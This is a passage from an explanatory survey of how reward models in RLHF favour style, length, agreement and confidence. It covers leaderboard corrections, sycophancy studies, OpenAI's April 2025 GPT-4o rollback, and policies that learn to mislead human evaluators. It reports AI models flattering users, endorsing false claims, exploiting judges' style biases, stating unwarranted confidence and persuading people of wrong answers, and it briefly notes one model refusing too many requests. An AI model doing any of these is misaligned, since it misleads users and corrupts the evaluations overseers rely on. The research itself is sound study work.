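*From Lists to Emojis* examines seven features of answers: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are". For each feature except length, the researchers took 200 answers that had it, removed it, and tested which version various models preferred. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, which are language models that judge answers, and several reward models, which give each answer a numerical score.

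| How often the scorer preferred the version with the feature | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
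| ArmoRM reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

The two judges favored every feature. The reward models also favored bold text, but their preferences on emojis and exclamation marks differed, so policies trained against different reward models would learn different styles. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of content separately, was close to neutral on lists and emojis but had one of the strongest preferences for bold. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove other biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX and a stronger preference for lists.

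These figures count a tie as half a win. GPT-4 called 53% of the list pairs a tie, preferred the list in 44.5% and preferred the plain version in 2.5%. Those counts give 71%, somewhat less than the 75.8% in the paper's main results. GPT-4 was therefore often indifferent to lists, but when it chose, it nearly always chose the list. The reward models in the table never tied, and, as with the counterfactual pairs, their percentages don't show how large their preferences were.

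The paper treats 50% as the unbiased result, which assumes that formatting never helps a reader. That assumption is doubtful for lists, because people also prefer structured answers, but it's more plausible for emojis and links. In Chatbot Arena votes, people favored length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, as GPT-4 did, though usually less strongly. They did not share its preference for emojis and links.

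#### How little data it takes

To see how a format preference gets into a reward model, the researchers removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain one, and trained a reward model on the mixture. With no added pairs, the model preferred the list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 comparisons, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. Doubling that share raised the rate only to 79.5%. Bold text needed more examples, with the rate rising from 57.5% with no added pairs to 61% at 0.14% and 88% at 0.7%.

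A hundred comparisons would probably have less effect on a reward model trained on an ordinary dataset. In this experiment, the added pairs were the only training data about lists, and their labels all agreed. In ordinary data, lists appear in both winning and losing responses, so a few careless labels would be outnumbered. The experiment is closer to what happens with a rare format, such as emojis, which may appear in only a handful of comparisons.

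Removing a format from the comparisons doesn't guarantee that the reward model will be neutral about it. The figure for bold text was 57.5% even without any bold text in the data, perhaps because the underlying language model already associates the format with good answers.

#### From the reward model to the policy

Best-of-n sampling using a reward model with implanted preferences for bold text and lists raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases were modest partly because the language model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3, already used both formats heavily.

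For the training experiments, the researchers started from a plainer version of Llama 3 and used the same kind of biased reward model. They compared ordinary DPO, where the starting model writes all the answers in advance, with two online methods, PPO and DPO repeated over three rounds. In the online methods, the policy writes new answers as it learns and the reward model scores them.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
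|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

All three methods used the same number of queries to the reward model, so the online methods' extra formatting isn't due to more feedback. It comes partly from scoring the policy's newest answers, which already contain more lists and bold text than the starting model's. The three-round version also reset the reference policy after each round, so the KL penalty limited the change in each round but not the total change. By the formula for the optimal policy, each round multiplies the odds of a style by another factor of exp(gap/β). In the bread example, with a gap of 2 and β at 1, one round raises the share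 of padded answers from 10% to 45%, a second raises it to 86% and a third to 98%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by three.

The win rate tripled over three rounds, while the scores on maths and programming hardly changed. This is consistent with style exploitation, but those tests measure only part of a chatbot's quality, and training may have improved other parts. The experiment also had no matching online run with an unbiased reward model, so it's unclear how much of the formatting came from the implanted preference. In a separate experiment with ordinary DPO, even the reward model trained without any formatted answers made the policy use more bold text and lists.

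The win rate is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 itself favours lists and bold text. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of language models as judges, finds that the judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A developer who trains a policy on a score that favours lists, then tests it with a judge that also favours them, will see scores improve at both stages.

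### Correcting the leaderboards

The win rate in that experiment comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers it wrote itself. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily change win rates on the original version. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

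Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term represents the model's overall quality, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens large differences in length. One standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76φ and three standard deviations add 0.995φ, so an answer that is already long gains little from being longer. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the win rate is recomputed.

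A developer might try to game the correction by shortening answers wherever the model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and restore the lost score. Dubois and colleagues discourage this by penalising large values of the length coefficient, φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model term first.

With the length correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed. An older GPT-4 model that gave short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places in the ranking. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues take as a sign that those models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

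Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07. The Arena ranking was based on people's votes and had no correction for length at the time, so the result suggests that GPT-4 overrates length more than people do, though it doesn't show that people rate length correctly.

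The correction is also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey requests for a particular length and found that its corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. We can't tell from the corrected score whether longer answers really are better or the regression missed part of the bias.

#### Style control on Chatbot Arena

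Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, 2024) describes the method. Arena computes its scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes between pairs of language models. The correction adds terms for how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists.

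The length feature is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length mattered far more than the other three features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

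GPT-4o-mini's high ranking on Chatbot Arena surprised many people because it was a small, cheap model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused too many requests. Style therefore explains only part of the ranking, and correcting for length and formatting does not remove the effect of refusals.

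A correction of this kind covers only the features someone thought to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer, after newer models had become more expressive. Developers have a reason to look for features that voters like. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to optimise for human preference, but did not say whether the customisation concerned style.

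By 28 October 2026, style control had become the default view of the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, contains correct answers and subtly wrong ones, each in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. A reward model that relies on style will score a detailed, formatted wrong answer above a concise correct one. The benchmark can therefore measure whether style outweighs correctness, which a regression on votes can only estimate indirectly by correcting for style afterwards.

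### Information and padding

None of these corrections settles whether length is a spurious feature. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational and that something else may increase both length and quality. They give the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and more likely to be right. If voters reward the working, a correction for length removes some of the credit the answer deserves.

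The sample answers in Singhal and colleagues' paper include both useful and less useful increases in length. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it gave a much longer answer and correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model originally mentioned muscle memory in one sentence. After PPO, it added six sentences that covered discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. These additions improve the answer much less than the correct choice of nails does, but a token count only shows that both answers got longer.

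Other evidence suggests that models often write more when they have less relevant knowledge. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones and tended to show signs of uncertainty, such as high perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text). Judges built on GPT-4 still preferred long answers, even wrong ones. If this pattern is common, a model's longer answers can be worse than its shorter ones even in a dataset where length goes with higher quality overall because better models write more.

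People make a related mistake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is short, but has to know or look up the fact to notice an error.

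Some researchers therefore try to reward information without rewarding length. *One Bias After Another* cites work that explains length bias through two components, how desirable an answer is and how much information it contains, rather than as a simple spurious correlation. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer by how accurately a model can reconstruct the user's instruction from it alone. Extra text helps only if it is on topic, since digressions would lead to the wrong instruction. The paper reports better results on tests with verifiable answers, without correspondingly longer answers.

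An answer can stay on topic without being informative, though. In the bread example, repeating the question at the start of the answer makes the question very easy to reconstruct but tells the reader nothing. Answers did not get longer in the experiments, which is reassuring, but a policy under stronger optimization pressure might learn to pad its answers this way.

Even a perfect measure of information would not determine the right length, because readers want different amounts. Someone kneading dough may need one sentence about gluten, while someone writing a cookery book may want a page. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length is undefined for many requests and proposes stating it in the instruction. A judge can then compare only the answers that kept to the limit. This removes the ambiguity in a test, but most users don't specify a length, and a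 reward model still has to score the answers they receive.

The most direct tests of whether reward models favor padding compare responses that have the same substance but different lengths. Mathematics suits these tests because a correct solution can be made much longer without becoming more correct.

Developers have trained newer reward models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and other researchers subtract the estimated effect of length from the score. These corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* finds that several leading reward models now penalise verbosity so heavily that they sometimes prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. A policy trained on such a score could raise its reward by leaving out steps that a reader needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere.

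## Agreement with the user and confident wording

Padding adds little to any answer, so a reward model can penalize it and be roughly right most of the time. Agreement and confidence are harder to score because whether they are faults depends on the facts. A good answer agrees with a user who writes that bread dough has to rest so that the gluten can relax, but disagrees with one who writes that it has to rest so that the salt can evaporate. Confident wording such as "certainly" likewise helps readers if the answer is true but misleads them if it is false.

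Suppose users who state a belief are right 80% of the time, so answers that agree with them are too, and the reward model can't detect which users are wrong. A reward model fitted to this data will give agreement a bonus because agreement predicts quality, just as the earlier regression gave weight to style. The bonus favours the wrong answer on 20% of prompts. If a developer subtracts enough to reverse it, the reward favours the wrong answer on the other 80%. If the developer subtracts just enough to cancel it, the reward favours neither answer, which doesn't help users who are wrong. No fixed adjustment works, because the right one depends on whether the user is right.

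Researchers call unwanted agreement sycophancy, but they define it differently. Some count only agreement with a false claim, while others include matters of taste, such as praising a poem because the user wrote it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticize current research for not evaluating how people perceive the answers.

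### What the preference data rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. In another test, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2), even though the user said they were really not sure.

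To test whether preference data encourages this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more in line with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of new comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data did about as well, so the features capture most of what that reward model had learned to predict.

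Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer was preferred, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. The ranking somewhat overstates how well belief-matching predicts preference, because its figure combines two features (matching beliefs the user states and matching beliefs the user implies) whose separate effects the regression couldn't estimate reliably.

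No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With β at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy shows that this gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 11, so a policy that agreed with a false claim 10% of the time would agree 55% of the time. This assumes that the reward model gives the same bonus on every prompt and otherwise scores the answers equally. A reward model that also rewards truth will lead to less agreement with false claims.

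### Choosing between a correction and a persuasive falsehood

Sharma and colleagues then tested the choice directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each, they compared a convincing paragraph in favour of the misconception, a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", and a correction that explained the error. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the convincing paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the convincing paragraph above the explained correction 45% of the time.

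The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the agreeing answer is a paragraph with arguments and the correction is a short sentence. The 45% figure is a fairer comparison because the corrections include explanations, but the falsehood still had an advantage. The researchers had asked a model to write subtle, persuasive deceptions, generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They don't describe doing the same for the explained corrections. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also disputable, including the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing. The researchers warn that some statements on their list may be true.

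People also sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction with an explanation. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors, and the falsehoods probably just persuaded them.

### Optimisation did not always increase sycophancy

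Optimising a policy against a reward model that sometimes prefers sycophantic answers does not always increase every form of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. Selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. In a separate run with a different reward model, feedback again became more biased and the model adopted users' wrong answers more often, but how often it repeated mistakes about poems showed no clear trend. The reward model, the starting policy and the prompts all differed between the two runs, so it's unclear which of them caused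 the difference in results.

Even when sycophancy falls, the reward model may not be working well. The researchers also began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish truthful answers to some extent, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect that ability.

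A harder test used a policy instructed to defend the misconceptions. Even with 4,096 sampled answers per misconception, the reward model's top choice failed to refute about 75% of the hardest ones. A scorer that always picked a truthful answer when one existed would have failed on about 25%, because the policy never produced a truthful answer for those. The reward model's own errors account for the other 50 percentage points.

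Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must contribute. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every model that had been trained further. This training included supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference optimisation, so the finding doesn't by itself show that reward models are the cause. Yao and colleagues also distinguish a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin.

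### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation will increase agreement with a false claim. They take a prompt in which the user is wrong and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. If p is the reference policy's probability of agreeing, then for the optimal policy

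change in probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the usual normalising sum. Everything except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When the KL penalty is strong (β is large), exp(reward/β) is nearly linear in the reward, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average. With a weaker penalty, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so comparing averages may no longer predict whether agreement increases.

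Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are so well explained that they score 4. Corrections then average only 0.2, so weak optimisation favours agreement. At β = 2, the optimal policy agrees 56% of the time. This share falls to 42% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.5, where most answers are the high-scoring corrections. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers score extremely high, strong optimisation can increase agreement even though corrections score higher on average. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore wrongly predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce agreement.

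Best-of-n sampling has a similar condition, but it depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on whether the highest-ranked answers agree with the user or correct the user.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the change is small when the reference policy almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge should be nearly immune. Yao and colleagues found that when the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which fits that inference poorly. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the formula uses the probability that the model backs down after an objection, which can be substantial even if the model holds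 its answer firmly when nobody objects.

#### From annotators to the reward gap

How much higher agreeing answers score than correcting ones depends on the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, a positive average still guarantees that agreeing answers score higher on average, provided it is large enough compared with the fitting error.

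How often annotators side with the user isn't enough to predict whether a reward model will favor agreement, because the average log-odds can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Annotators then choose agreement in 63% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.16, so agreeing answers score lower on average.

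Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. Annotators may like a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer answers that agree with it. The second effect should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models. Sharma and colleagues analysed data collected this way by Bai and colleagues, whose crowdworkers judged answers within their own conversations.

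#### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using factual questions to which a user had added a doubtful suggestion or an objection. For each question, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Larger reward models did no better than smaller ones, though the range of sizes was again narrow.

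On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correcting the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise found, using counterfactual pairs, that reward models did not favour sycophantic answers more than people did. Sycophancy seems to be a failure on a large minority of prompts rather than a general preference like the one for lists.

The two sets of answers also differ in style. For the agreeing answers, the model was instructed not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made them more assertive and encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a misconception.

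The researchers then split the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user scored higher than answers that didn't, and applied best-of-n sampling with a different language model. As n increased, agreement rose on the prompts where it scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms that scores measured on one model's answers can predict how selection changes another's, and a developer could use such predictions before training. The result is less informative about the cause, because the same reward model was used for both the prediction and the selection. A publicly available model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

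#### A penalty that depends on the prompt

The proposed correction keeps training from increasing agreement while changing the policy as little as possible. Among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the reference policy does, Shapira and colleagues find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

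λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Subtracting λ divides m₁ by exp(λ/β), and this value of λ makes the two averages equal. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.45 at β = 2 and zero at β = 1, where training already reduces agreement. The required penalty therefore depends on the strength of optimisation, even for the same reward model and prompt.

The formula avoids the problem with a fixed penalty because it applies only where the user is wrong. But the developer has to know when the user is wrong, and could often use that knowledge to reward the correct answer directly. The method also needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement implied by what an answer omits, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways it misses. Since computing a separate λ for every prompt is impractical, the researchers derive a version with one shared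 penalty for all false claims, which limits agreement only on average.

Even if everything works, the method guarantees only that agreement won't rise above the reference policy's level. If a model accepted a false claim 30% of the time before training, and ordinary training would have raised that rate, the penalty keeps it at 30%. Shapira and colleagues haven't tried the correction in training. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but it is unknown whether the exact penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

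### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

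According to the second post, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A penalty on compliments would not have addressed most of these behaviours.

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

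When a reward combines several signals, a moderate change in their weights can turn a penalty for a behaviour into a reward, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so training starts to increase flattery instead of reducing it.

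OpenAI believes that something like this happened. It says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. But it calls this an early assessment, and its posts contain no experiment that removes the new signal and retrains the model. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The added signal, the changed behaviour and the rollback are firmly established, but any account of how much each change contributed is still a plausible guess.

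The ratings are an extreme case of what Shapira and colleagues warn about, because the person who rates the answer is always the person who asked the question. According to the first post, OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can enjoy being told that a plan is brilliant and press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the plan was any good.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The company released the update because of the positive user results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

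Those user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI had checked the model with the same kind of user approval it had partly trained it on. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would pass such a check more easily than an honest one. The same problem arises when a judge that favours lists evaluates a policy trained to write them. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

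### High stated confidence

A reward model can favour confident answers, just as it favours agreement, even when the confidence is unwarranted. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by appending confidence scores from 0 to 10 to answers from RewardBench, the accuracy test mentioned earlier. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question explained the scale to the reward model.

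When two versions of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score. This is reasonable for good answers, but the models did the same for answers that RewardBench marks as worse. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without confidence scores. The tests covered ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO.

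This is a cleaner test than most counterfactual pairs because adding a number doesn't rewrite the answer. It's also narrower, since people seldom see "Confidence: 9" at the end of an answer, and the results don't show that reward models respond the same way to confident phrasing. Other evidence suggests they might. An authoritative tone predicted human preference in Sharma and colleagues' data, Hosking and Blunsom found that assertive wording affects which errors people notice, and in measurements from 2026, reward models scored hedged answers lower.

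Trained policies show the expected result. Leng and colleagues asked models for their confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. The earlier versions used a wide range of scores, while those trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top.

#### Two ways to reward appropriate confidence

The first remedy, which Leng and colleagues call PPO-M, changes the reward model. They take an existing reward model and continue training it on four versions of each comparison: the chosen and rejected answers, each with high and with low confidence. The loss has one term that pushes the chosen answer's score up when its confidence is high, and another that pushes the rejected answer's score up when its confidence is low:

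loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Neither term compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so the method needs a reward model that can already distinguish them. After this training, the reward model scored rejected answers higher when they came with low confidence than with high confidence, and its ranking of ordinary answers hardly changed.

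The loss treats "chosen" answers as right and "rejected" answers as wrong, so if both answers in a pair are wrong, it still rewards confidence in the better one. Leng and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score.

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. During training, it removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

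reward = score + 2 · (score − running average) · (s − 0.5)

If the running average is 1, a good answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 with a stated confidence of 90% and 1.4 with a stated confidence of 10%. A poor answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that the reward model scores above the running average.

The formula rearranges to the running average plus 2s times the amount by which the score exceeds that average. Because this is linear in the stated confidence s, a policy maximises its reward by stating complete confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and no confidence otherwise. It would never state an intermediate level such as 60%. Any improvement in calibration therefore depends on training stopping before the policy reaches this optimum.

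The running average also combines scores from different prompts, which aren't comparable. If answers about tax tend to score 7 and answers about bread tend to score 3, the average falls between them, and PPO-C trains the policy to express high confidence about tax and low confidence about bread, regardless of how accurate its answers are.

#### What the remedies achieved

Leng and colleagues measured the results with expected calibration error. This groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If the answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, that group has a gap of 30 points. (This is calibration of the policy's own claims about its answers, as distinct from the calibration of a reward model's predictions about which answer people will prefer.)

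The experiments trained two models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and tested them on six sets of questions. Ordinary PPO generally made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. Compared with ordinary PPO, both remedies reduced calibration error and kept accuracy about the same or better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PPO-M lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A control run that asked for confidence scores during training but kept the original reward model was less well calibrated, which suggests that changing the reward produced at least part of the gain.

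The improvement is in the confidence score that the model gives when asked. A policy could learn to end an answer with an accurate "4 out of 10" while still wording the answer as though there were no doubt, and most users will read only the wording.

### Wrong answers that convince people

If people and reward models both favour agreeable, confident answers, training could teach a policy to persuade people of falsehoods. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines this by having people evaluate a policy's programs and its answers to questions. It concludes that training on an imperfect reward teaches the policy to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong.

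As a control, the researchers replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, which rewarded an answer to a question only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward did not encourage the policy to improve its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and people often chose "unsure".

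The effect didn't appear when the reward measured only correctness, which supports the view that the imperfect reward causes the persuasion. The control also shows that human approval, which overrates a persuasive policy, can underrate one that gives correct answers with poor explanations, because evaluators have little reason to believe those answers. A reward for correctness alone avoids teaching persuasion, but it requires questions with known answers and gives the policy no credit for explaining itself well enough for a reader to check.

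## How training pushes the policy beyond the reward model's data

Style preferences in preference data are often small. In Park and colleagues' dialogues, preferred answers were only 5% longer than rejected ones, yet training roughly doubled the length of the policy's answers. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A small preference can still change the policy's behaviour a lot, because the effect also depends on β and on how much the policy's answers already vary.

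### How far each feature moves

Suppose some feature f of the reference policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the reward model adds w points for each unit of f. The optimal policy multiplies the density of f by exp(wf/β), so the exponent of the normal density becomes

−(f − m)² / 2v + wf/β = −(f − m − vw/β)² / 2v + a constant

This is another normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean has moved by

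shift = v · w / β

If the reward is a weighted sum of several independent features, training shifts each feature's average by its variance times its weight, divided by β. Doubling a feature's weight therefore doubles its shift, while doubling its standard deviation quadruples it. As a result, the features that already vary most across the policy's outputs tend to change most.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The weights are 0.48 on quality and 0.16 on style, as in the earlier regression. Among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, style has a standard deviation of 1 and quality only 0.2, because a model can present the same knowledge in many ways, but that knowledge usually varies little between attempts. An answer's true value is its quality minus 0.05 times the square of its style, so ordinary variation in style reduces the value only slightly, while extreme styles reduce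 it a lot.

| Change from the reference policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| Average style | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| Average reward | +0.35 | +0.70 |
| Average true value | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.7 | 7.0 |

As β gets smaller, reward and quality both keep rising, but true value peaks when β is about 0.13, returns to its starting level at about 0.07, and is below that level at 0.05. Style has a third of the weight of quality but 25 times the variance, so it supplies about 74% of the gain in reward.

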